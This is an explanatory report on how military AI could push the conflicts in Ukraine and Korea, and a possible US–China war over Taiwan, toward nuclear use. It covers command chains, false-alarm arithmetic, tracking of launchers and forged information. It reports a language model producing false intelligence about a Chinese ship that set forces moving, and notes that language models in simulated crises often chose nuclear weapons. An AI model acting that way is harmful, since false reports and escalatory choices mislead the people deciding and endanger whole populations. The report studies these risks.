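# AI and Nuclear Escalation Risk in Ukraine, Korea and a US–China War

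## Nuclear forces, military AI and the three conflicts

Nuclear escalation occurs when a crisis or conventional war grows until one side uses a nuclear weapon. Russia's war against Ukraine, the standoff between North and South Korea, and a possible war between the United States and China over Taiwan all carry this risk, and the armed forces involved are adopting artificial intelligence (AI). Military AI is software for tasks that used to need a person's eye or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite photograph or proposing targets. Most of it has no direct connection with nuclear weapons, but it can still affect nuclear decisions because the rest of the war shapes what leaders know and how much time they have to decide.

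Several governments have promised that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That promise covers only the last minutes of a process that starts with sensor data.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. China's NC3 is a good example because estimates of its timing are public.

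China has at least three early-warning satellites that use infrared sensors to detect the heat of a missile's engine. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearly survey of arsenals from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites a US Department of Defense assessment that the satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental ballistic missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then confirm the detection. Russia and the United States both require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before they authorise a retaliatory launch, a rule known as dual phenomenology. China appears to be building the same check.

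The rest of the chain consists of people, starting with officers at command posts who collect and analyse the data and pass it upward. A 2024 study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), places nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. Command decisions come from a Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing. In a nuclear campaign, the order would most likely go straight from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commanders who would run a conventional campaign.

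An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. To launch its own missiles before the warheads land, China would have about 25 minutes after the first alert to confirm the attack by radar, assess it, decide on a response, give the order and launch. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast would leave much less time.

In the United States, Russia and France, the national leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while China may require the agreement of a collective body. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military headquarters for US nuclear forces, is under the president. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists nuclear operations, running NC3 and missile threat assessment among its missions, and names Admiral Richard Correll as its commander since December 2025. The judgment of lower-ranking officers also matters. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav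 Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack.

### Four uses of AI

AI can be used at several points in this chain, and it can also matter when used outside it. People often conflate four uses of military AI that differ in how close they come to a nuclear weapon and how much the public knows about them.

Guidance software steers a drone or a missile, for instance by recognising the target in the camera image after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. In a June 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and escalation, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer record several cases in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. The use of AI guidance in nuclear-capable weapons is less well documented. Saalman lists AI-aided precision guidance in China's DF-26, a missile that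 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, but her survey relies on technical, media and industry reports where governments publish little. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, will reportedly operate autonomously. Russia launched the submarine meant to carry it in November 2025, but the submarine had not entered service by the end of the year.

Armed forces already use analysis software in conventional wars to sort satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written for the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among AI's military applications and says many of these have already appeared in Ukraine and Iran. It is less certain whether similar software processes missile-warning data. Saalman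 reports that Chinese radars and early-warning platforms use AI for situational awareness, but without official Chinese confirmation of what it does there.

A decision-support system sorts data, identifies targets or proposes options, and leaves the choice to a person. In a SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three functions. A descriptive system might map enemy units, a predictive one might forecast where they will be tomorrow, and a prescriptive one might give a commander a ranked list of strikes. Commanders already use such tools in conventional operations. Outsiders do not know whether a president's advisers would consult one in a nuclear crisis.

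Functions inside NC3 are the least visible. A program belongs to this group because of where it runs. An image classifier that looks for tanks is ordinary intelligence software, but it becomes part of NC3 when it processes pictures from a missile-warning satellite. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They assume that it mainly does support work, such as predicting equipment failures, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces, and that it stays out of launch authority, targeting and crisis decision support. Every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret, and their chapter calls the extent of integration an area of growing uncertainty. The United States publishes the most, but even there Saalman can only point to areas where AI "may have been" or is being built in, including diagnostics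 for NC3 equipment.

American commanders want more military AI. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in October 2024 that superiority in AI allows "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). Cotton also insisted on keeping a human decision in the loop. Correll has since said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly in fields such as command and control, sensing, analysis, planning and logistics would gain a "possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. These statements show intent but do not establish that any particular system is in service.

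Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that the boundary of NC3 is the right thing to watch, because an AI-produced assessment can reach a leader through ordinary intelligence channels without any change to the nuclear system. If Williams is right, the analysis and decision-support software in open use today matters at least as much as whatever software is inside the secret networks.

### The vocabulary of escalation

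Analysts classify the routes to nuclear use by intent. Escalation is deliberate when a leader chooses to use nuclear weapons to gain something or avoid defeat, as when a state whose army is collapsing fires one nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's advance. It is inadvertent when a state's deliberate conventional act leads its opponent to use nuclear weapons, which the state neither intended nor foresaw. For example, a state might disable a satellite to blind its opponent's conventional missiles without realising that the opponent also relies on that satellite for warning of nuclear attack. The opponent might then conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Escalation is accidental when it starts from a false alarm, a malfunction or an unauthorised act, as would have happened in 1983 if Petrov had passed on the warning as genuine and Moscow had launched in response.

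The satellite example depends on entanglement, which means that nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, sensors or networks, so an attack on one also hits the other. Russia's Iskander launcher, for example, fires short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. An enemy who sees a launcher being readied, or bombs one, cannot be sure which kind it carries. Kristensen and Korda list China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia as the five states with such dual-capable missiles in service.

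A counterforce strike is an attack, nuclear or conventional, meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they are used, such as a salvo against missile silos. It is risky for the attacker if the enemy has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A missile submarine hidden in the ocean provides this capability because it survives even if every silo and airfield at home is destroyed.

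Silos can't move, and a single missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten of them. This vulnerability is the reason for launch on warning, which means launching after an attack is detected but before it lands. If American sensors indicated that many Russian missiles were incoming, the president could launch the 400 US land-based missiles before the warheads arrived. Russia and the United States both keep forces ready to do this. They hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda believe are on high alert on ballistic missiles.

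No first use is a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China has made this pledge, so its stated policy would rule out a nuclear response even if American conventional missiles sank a Chinese fleet. Russia and the United States both reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first. China repeated its pledge in November 2025. The US Department of Defense believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which means launching missiles once an incoming attack is detected, before it lands. This is consistent with the pledge if the attack is real, but launching on a false warning would be first use.

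Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea has no nuclear weapons of its own and relies on such a promise from the United States.

### The three conflicts

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the fighting continues. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but three nuclear-armed NATO members, the United States, Britain and France, have backed it. Russia has the world's largest stockpile, with about 4,400 usable warheads. Russian, American and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). In early December, Ukraine's partners were preparing a common position for peace talks, Fenbert reported in *Officials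 from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026). Days later, the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round of three-way talks before the end of the year.

The 1953 armistice halted the Korean War, but no peace treaty has followed. North Korea has probably assembled around 60 warheads and holds enough fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for at least 90. It faces South Korea and the United States in the most lopsided of the three nuclear balances. North Korea is working to narrow the gap with short-range weapons for the region and intercontinental missiles for more distant targets.

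The war over Taiwan is hypothetical. Beijing claims the island, which governs itself and has no nuclear weapons. The United States supplies Taiwan with arms, but no treaty obliges it to defend the island. China's stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and Kristensen and Korda expect it to keep growing. China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles.

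The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while "stored" ones would need some preparation before use. The usable stockpile is the sum of the two.

| State | Conflict | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Ukraine | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
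| United States | All three, as backer or party | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| China | Taiwan | 34 | 586 | 620 | 0 |
| France | Ukraine, as backer | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 |
| United Kingdom | Ukraine, as backer | 120 | 105 | 225 | 0 |
| North Korea | Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Not available |

These numbers are less certain than they look. Correll told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than the table lists. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is based partly on private remarks by US officials. The New START treaty, under which Russia and the United States declared their long-range deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so estimates of their arsenals, the two largest, have also become harder to check.

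### Evidence without a nuclear war

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Researchers therefore have no set of cases in which a conventional war turned nuclear, with or without AI, and all evidence on the subject is indirect.

Theorists can describe how a use of AI could lead to a nuclear launch and what conditions that would require, but not how often those conditions will occur together. Near misses such as Petrov's show that warning systems fail and that a person can catch the failure. They are too few, and too much about them remains secret, to estimate how often either happens. The war in Ukraine provides better evidence because AI-enabled weapons are being used to attack a nuclear-armed state. Observers can list the strikes Russia has absorbed without a nuclear response, but they can't tell from that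 list how close its leaders came to one or whether Kim Jong Un would show the same restraint.

For Korea and Taiwan, most of the evidence is doctrine and hardware, which show what a state has prepared for but are a weaker guide to what its leaders would do under attack. The hardware can also be ambiguous. For instance, the US Department of Defense believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, but nobody has shown publicly whether any carry nuclear warheads. Government pledges about AI similarly put a state's position on record, but outsiders have little way to check compliance inside a secret network.

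Unlike historical evidence, experiments can compare the same crisis with and without AI, but they are less realistic. Volunteers in a wargame face no real consequences if they launch missiles. Having a language model play a president provides evidence about language models, which matters mainly to the extent that real staffs come to rely on them. Expert forecasts supply actual probabilities, which can be used to rank the three conflicts. But they draw on all the other evidence and share its gaps, and there is no series of past nuclear wars against which to check the forecasters' accuracy.

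## How AI could make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear

Analysts who connect AI with nuclear war worry more often about how AI will change the conventional war that comes first, and with it what leaders believe and fear, than about a government letting a machine decide on a launch. Most do not expect a government to do that. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is one example of this view. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), however, discusses the possibility that a state might deliberately automate part of its arsenal to make its threats more believable.

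Five mechanisms recur in the literature. Each is a chain of steps that must all happen, so it can be unlikely overall even if each step is plausible. For example, if a chain has four steps, and each has a 50% chance once the one before has happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. But the mechanisms can reinforce each other, so dismissing them one at a time is a mistake.

### Less time to decide

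When one side uses AI to sort intelligence, choose targets and plan strikes faster, the other must keep pace or lose forces, so it adopts AI too and shortens its own procedures. Both sides then have less time to respond after the first sign of an attack. Their leaders have fewer chances to check a report, consult an ally or telephone the enemy, and are more likely to give orders based on a mistaken first impression.

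*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) reports that Chinese analysts worry that American advances in AI could overwhelm China's air defences and leave commanders less time to respond to an imminent attack. One weapon that worries them is an American anti-ship missile that uses AI to go after high-priority targets.

How much the lost time matters depends on how a state keeps its nuclear weapons. In their SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer consider the problem most relevant to Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A mistaken decision in those countries would take longer to carry out, which might give someone time to catch the mistake. China would lose some of that protection if it does move to launch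 on warning.

AI could, however, give leaders more time to respond to a missile attack. It does not make missiles fly faster, and much of the delay in responding comes from people assessing the data. If software did in two minutes what takes a group of officers ten, leaders would have eight more minutes to think, provided the government did not use the time saved to plan for a faster launch. The argument is weaker for the conventional fighting beforehand, where there is no fixed flight time and the two armies set the pace.

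Software can also use up time by producing more material than anyone can read. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin warn that reports, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. A president with 20 minutes and 50 conflicting assessments may be worse off than one with ten minutes and two assessments.

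### False alarms and automation bias

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated in how they detect and track possible launches. AI could take on more of the next step, classifying what the sensors detect. Analysts fear a sequence in which the software labels a harmless but unusual signal an attack, and the officer on duty accepts the label because the system is usually right. The assessment then goes up the chain of command as fact, and a leader orders a launch.

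The officer contributes to this through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that this bias is not new to armed forces, which have long used automated systems. They also think that understanding a system does not fully prevent the bias, because someone who knows exactly how the system works may still lack the time to check a particular output.

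A worked example shows how much depends on the circumstances in which the alarm sounds. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when no attack is under way. These figures are invented, as the real ones are secret. The chance of an attack before anyone has looked at the alarm is called the prior, and Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is right:

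chance that the alarm is right = (0.99 × prior) ÷ (0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior))

The table applies this to a million checks in calm times, with a prior of 1 in 10,000, and a million in a crisis, with a prior of 1 in 100.

| In a million checks | Calm (prior 1 in 10,000) | Crisis (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | 990 |
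| Chance that an alarm is right | about 9% | about 91% |

The system gives almost the same number of false alarms in both columns, but a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis because a sensible officer is much more likely to act on it. In calm times about ten alarms in eleven are false, so an officer who knows this has good reason to wait. In a crisis about ten in eleven are real, so waiting looks reckless, and the officer can't tell the false alarm from the ten real ones.

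The example assumes that people know how likely an attack is before the alarm sounds, but in practice they would be guessing. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 but a frightened leader believes it is 1 in 100, the leader will treat an alarm with a 9% chance of being right as if it had a 91% chance. The example also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same in war. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Engineers can only train and test warning software on the data they have, and nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack. If jamming and large numbers of conventional missiles raised the false-alarm rate to 1%, an alarm in a crisis would be right only half the time, even with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, but staff would still believe it had a 91% chance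 of being right.

The best protection against a false alarm is a second sensor, which the Russian and American rule of dual phenomenology requires. If both sensors in the example had the same error rates and failed independently, they would both give a false alarm once in a million checks, and even in calm times an alarm from both would be right about 99% of the time. This makes a nuclear war from a single faulty reading very unlikely. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and radar data, a single flaw in the model can cause both alarms, so the second alarm adds little evidence.

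Intelligence reports do not go through such a check by default. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to help produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) states that the report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, and that the military began planning a response. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials found that the chatbot had misidentified its cargo and called off the operation. One of the four anonymous sources for CNN, which broke the story, said that the "entirely false" report "almost started a war" (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China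 ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

That last judgement is one person's opinion, boarding a merchant ship is several steps away from a nuclear exchange, and people caught the error in time. Still, the first half of the chain happened as the theory describes. People passed on a false output, and forces began to move because of it. This happened outside NC3, which fits the warning from Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative about ordinary intelligence channels.

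Officials can also misread a correct warning. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI rightly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for an attack. The launchers might equally be leaving their base because their owner fears being attacked. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish puzzles, which more data can solve, from mysteries, such as another government's intentions. Software can solve the puzzle of where a missile will land, but whether the enemy means to fire one is a mystery, and there is little historical data for predicting it.

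### Finding mobile launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding, and AI may make hiding harder. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) lists missiles, submarines, aircraft carriers, satellites and groups of leaders among the moving targets that armed forces could not reliably track until recently. Bracken attributes this change to AI, which combines data from space sensors, drones, computer vision and hacked phones.

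Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, compares this with the phone apps that American drivers can install for a discount on their car insurance. One reading of a phone's location and movement reveals little, but from many readings an insurer can learn a customer's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An intelligence service could in principle build a similar profile of a missile brigade from its fuel trucks, radio traffic and crews' phones.

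Some companies already advertise such services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that MizarVision, a Chinese firm, says on its website that it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific "in real time". The firm does not disclose its data sources, so the claim is weak evidence that it can do this and better evidence that customers want the service.

Better tracking of nuclear forces could lead to nuclear war by making a country fear losing them. A contributor to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. An attacker could then hope to disarm its enemy without using a nuclear weapon. The enemy, knowing this, would face "use it or lose it" pressure. In a crisis it may disperse its launchers early, let lower commanders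 fire on their own authority, or launch first.

Johnson adds that the attacker's real ability matters less than what the other side believes about it. In Johnson's reading, Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI and often cite outdated or inaccurate projections of budgets and deployments. As early as 2018, an article on the World Economic Forum's website warned that a system able to "see everything" might lead a rival to believe it could lose its ability to strike back.

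The chance of destroying an entire arsenal depends heavily on its size. If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all *n* launchers is *p*ⁿ.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | about 35% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.90 | about 0.003% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | about 90% | 0.1 |
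| 100 | 0.99 | about 37% | 1 |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher would have about a one-in-three chance of destroying all ten launchers in a small force, but would almost certainly face retaliation from a force of a hundred. Better tracking therefore makes small arsenals vulnerable first, and large ones only when the attack is close to perfect. Even a near-perfect attack could leave one or two missiles, but an attacker might count on missile defences to stop them.

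AI would help the attacker mainly by raising the chance of finding each launcher. If the attacker's weapons destroy 95% of the launchers it locates, and it has a 50% chance of locating each one, its chance of destroying all ten is about 0.06%. With a 95% chance of locating each one, its chance of destroying all ten rises to about 36%. Better search alone might therefore lead a reckless leader to consider an attack that would otherwise be almost certain to fail.

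This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which may well be false. Suppose the attacker relies on a single tracking network that has a 90% chance of finding every launcher and a 10% chance of finding none. Each launcher still faces a 90% chance of destruction, but the chance of losing all of them is now also 90%, whether the force has ten launchers or a hundred. Building more launchers of the same kind therefore does not help. The attacker still faces a 10% chance that the entire force survives to retaliate. AI could plausibly create this kind of dependence. If one model identifies all the launchers of a certain type, a trick that works against it once may work everywhere. This gives states a reason to have several different kinds of nuclear force as well as a large number of weapons.

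Chernavskikh and Palayer reach a similar conclusion without doing calculations. An attacker still needs many weapons to destroy submarines, silo fields and airbases across a continent, however good its software is. They expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, but consider the smaller, less varied forces of India, North Korea and Pakistan more exposed. They also think China is building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about American conventional weapons, which will probably become more autonomous.

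Bracken is more pessimistic and expects international security to become much more dangerous over the next 15 years. The difference is partly that the SIPRI paper covers the near term, and partly about whether missile forces can stay hidden as tracking improves. Bracken's own view that rivals soon copy or counter any military advantage gives some reason to think they can. A better decoy or a new routine for missile crews could undo years of work on tracking. The danger would be greatest before such a countermeasure was in place, particularly if a crisis occurred then.

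### Fast conventional strikes on entangled systems

AI could lead a country to attack an enemy's nuclear forces unintentionally. It helps an air force draw up target lists much faster than before, and some of the radars, command posts and missile bases on those lists also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. The staff who would normally notice have too little time or don't know about the nuclear role, so the strikes go ahead. The enemy loses parts of its nuclear system, cannot tell whether the attacker meant it, and considers using nuclear weapons while it still has them.

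Johnson's article on inadvertent escalation is the fullest treatment of this problem. It builds on Barry Posen's work, which identified three causes of such escalation in the Cold War. The first is the security dilemma, in which a step one state takes to protect itself looks like a threat to another. AI can worsen this because the same guidance or surveillance software may be used to defend a fleet or to hunt missile launchers, and an observer cannot tell which. The second is the confusion of battle, or "fog of war", which AI may add to by producing more unreliable information. The third is offensive doctrine. Armed forces like to blind the enemy at the start of a war by attacking its command networks, and AI makes such attacks look more likely to succeed.

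Johnson also uses Herman Kahn's image of escalation as a ladder, with 44 rungs from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Rivals can escalate inadvertently because they place the same step on different rungs. Johnson argues that AI is adding new rungs, such as a cyberattack on a shared command system or a drone swarm, and that rivals have never agreed where these belong on the ladder. The losing side may also take larger risks than its enemy expects. Johnson cites prospect theory, the finding that people gamble more to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and applies it to Chinese or North Korean leaders who fear losing Taiwan or fear for their own survival. A later article by Johnson sets out scenarios for a Taiwan war.

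The American military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A note that a bunker also houses a nuclear command post would be just as easy to miss. John Shanahan, a retired general quoted in the article, blamed people, saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. If he is right, the danger comes from faster software combined with fewer people trained to check it, and an armed force could reduce that danger by hiring and training more of them.

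Some analysts think AI in conventional warfare deserves more attention than AI inside nuclear command systems. Wilfred Wan, who heads SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, takes this view in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*. Wan cites the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian bombers in June 2025, arguing that the results could have been far worse if Moscow had taken it as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces.

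Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons, however, which is the main evidence against the mechanism. There is a second case in South Asia. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons either. Leaders are evidently very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even after a strike on an entangled target. But neither Russia nor Pakistan was about to lose most of its nuclear force, which is when the theory predicts nuclear use.

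Entanglement would be dangerous even without AI. States chose to put nuclear and conventional warheads on the same missiles, and human planners working slowly could also bomb the wrong bunker. Software might help by comparing every proposed target with a list of nuclear sites. Kimball suggests that governments discuss automated "firebreaks", blocks in command systems that would prevent AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such a block can protect only the sites that the attacker knows to be nuclear, and when systems are entangled, the attacker often will not know.

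### Forged information and catalytic war

In 2016 the website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) uses this episode to revive the Cold War idea of a "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other and stays unharmed itself. The original fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

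In a modern version, a third government or a militant group might interfere in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. It could release forged evidence that one of them has moved missiles out of their garrisons, or break into the other's warning network and make the intrusion look like the rival's work. The deceived state blames its rival and raises its nuclear alert. The rival, which has done nothing, sees an unprovoked threat and raises its own. Johnson argues that AI puts this within reach of more actors by lowering the cost and skill needed for cyberattacks and convincing forgeries.

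Forgeries could also raise the risk of escalation by frightening or angering the public. In 2018 a mistaken phone alert warned people in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile, and Johnson suggests that North Korea might imitate such alerts to cause panic. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2019, doctored images and false stories spread during an Indian election campaign and fed calls for retaliation against Pakistan. Wan notes that a large amount of AI-generated content circulated when the two countries fought in May 2025. A leader who answers an angry public with a threat may find it hard to withdraw, even after the forgery is exposed.

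This mechanism has the least evidence of the five. Johnson concedes that no catalytic nuclear war has occurred. No one has shown that the 2016 story involved AI, and a denial ended the matter. Nuclear-armed states also have their own satellites and radars, and a fake video of a launch doesn't create a radar track. To start a war by deception alone, a forger would have to falsify both public reports and secret sensor data, and keep up the deception while two highly motivated governments checked the evidence.

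A disinformation campaign could also make false alarms far more dangerous without anyone touching the warning system. It would do so if it raised a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, as in the false-alarm example. A false alarm would still have to occur during the campaign, which is a matter of luck unless the forger can cause one. Forged information seems more likely to make another mechanism worse than to start a nuclear war on its own.

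### Could AI make a crisis safer?

AI could also reduce several of these dangers. Agahi thinks it could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. In the false-alarm example, if better software cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, an alarm in calm times would be right about half the time instead of 9%, and one in a crisis about 99% of the time instead of 91%. People would trust such a system more, so each false alarm would be more dangerous, but there would be only a tenth as many. The system would be safer overall unless people became more than ten times as likely to act on each false alarm.

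Better surveillance can also reassure a state, because seeing its rival's launchers in their garrisons gives it less reason to fear a surprise attack. But it would need the same images to launch a surprise attack of its own, so its rival has more reason to fear one.

Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for instance on protecting NC3 against cyberattack, which would make a false-flag intrusion harder. But the department is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it for analysis and planning in Iran. The stabilising uses inside NC3 are thus getting less attention than the conventional uses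 that SIPRI and Wan worry about. A government that wanted better warning more than faster targeting could reverse these priorities.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants AI to help war planners understand escalation. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) opposes giving machines any authority over targets or launches, and thinks that much faster nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. Peters proposes a model of Chinese decision-making that includes profiles of individual leaders, their assumed aims, and each side's forces and stakes. Planners would use it to assess how China might respond to a particular American strike.

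Peters illustrates this with made-up results for a conventional attack that destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A commander who had thought of the attack as purely conventional would learn that the model put the risk of a nuclear strike at 12%. If that made the commander choose another target, the model would have prevented the kind of inadvertent escalation that Johnson describes.

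It is hard to know whether 12% is right. Forecasters can check a weather model against thousands of past days, but there is no record of Chinese responses to American attacks on Hainan. Peters writes that if AI models can predict an adversary's reactions better than humans can, it is irresponsible not to use them. No one can currently show that they do so for nuclear war, and language models playing national leaders in simulated crises have often chosen nuclear weapons. Human experts also lack past cases to check their predictions against, and their errors are no easier to measure. But a number such as 12% may carry more authority in a briefing than an adviser's "probably not", even though there is equally little evidence for it.

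A more modest use of language models avoids part of this problem. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI, describes running language models through hundreds of versions of a US–China war over Taiwan and a wider conflict, after supplying them with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. The stated aim is to explore how escalation builds or subsides, not to predict it. Planners can use these runs to find dangerous sequences of events they had overlooked and judge them on their merits, but not to estimate how likely they are.

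Slovic and Lin argue that accurate information, even from a perfect model, is not enough for a good decision, because feelings do not keep pace with numbers, an effect called psychic numbing. Their evidence is *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study with survey experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the fighting sooner and spare American troops. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

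The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, so the comparison made participants weigh the larger death toll more heavily. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike, which now looked moderate. Changing only the set of options had raised support, even though the casualty figures were accurate throughout.

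The experiment surveyed members of the public, not a president with military advisers, and it involved no AI. It is relevant to prescriptive decision-support systems, which produce sets of options. Peters would have a commander ask a model which of several nuclear strikes was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to bring a full-scale reply. Even if every figure in that comparison were correct, it could make one of the strikes look reasonable. Kimball similarly fears that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses from an algorithm and neglect solutions that are not on them. Designers could always include a non-nuclear option and a decision to wait, with their consequences described as fully as those of the strikes. The Iran experiment suggests that this would help only in part, since participants could choose to continue the ground war and 40% of them still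 preferred a nuclear strike.

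## The record of the Ukraine war

Since 2022 Ukraine has attacked Russian bomber bases, early-warning radars and the bridge to Crimea, partly with drones that can steer themselves. Russia has answered with conventional missiles and repeated nuclear threats, but it has not used a nuclear weapon. No other war has involved both AI-guided weapons and a large nuclear arsenal for so long. The war is an incomplete test of the theory because Russia has never been close to losing its ability to retaliate, and its army has retreated several times without collapsing.

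### From the readiness order to the new doctrine

When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. On 27 February he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to raise their readiness. The defence ministry said this meant more staff on each shift at nuclear command posts. US officials saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture after its threats, according to an article in Real Clear Defense (2026). The article argues that the threats still worked, because Western leaders held back weapons from Ukraine for fear of provoking Moscow.

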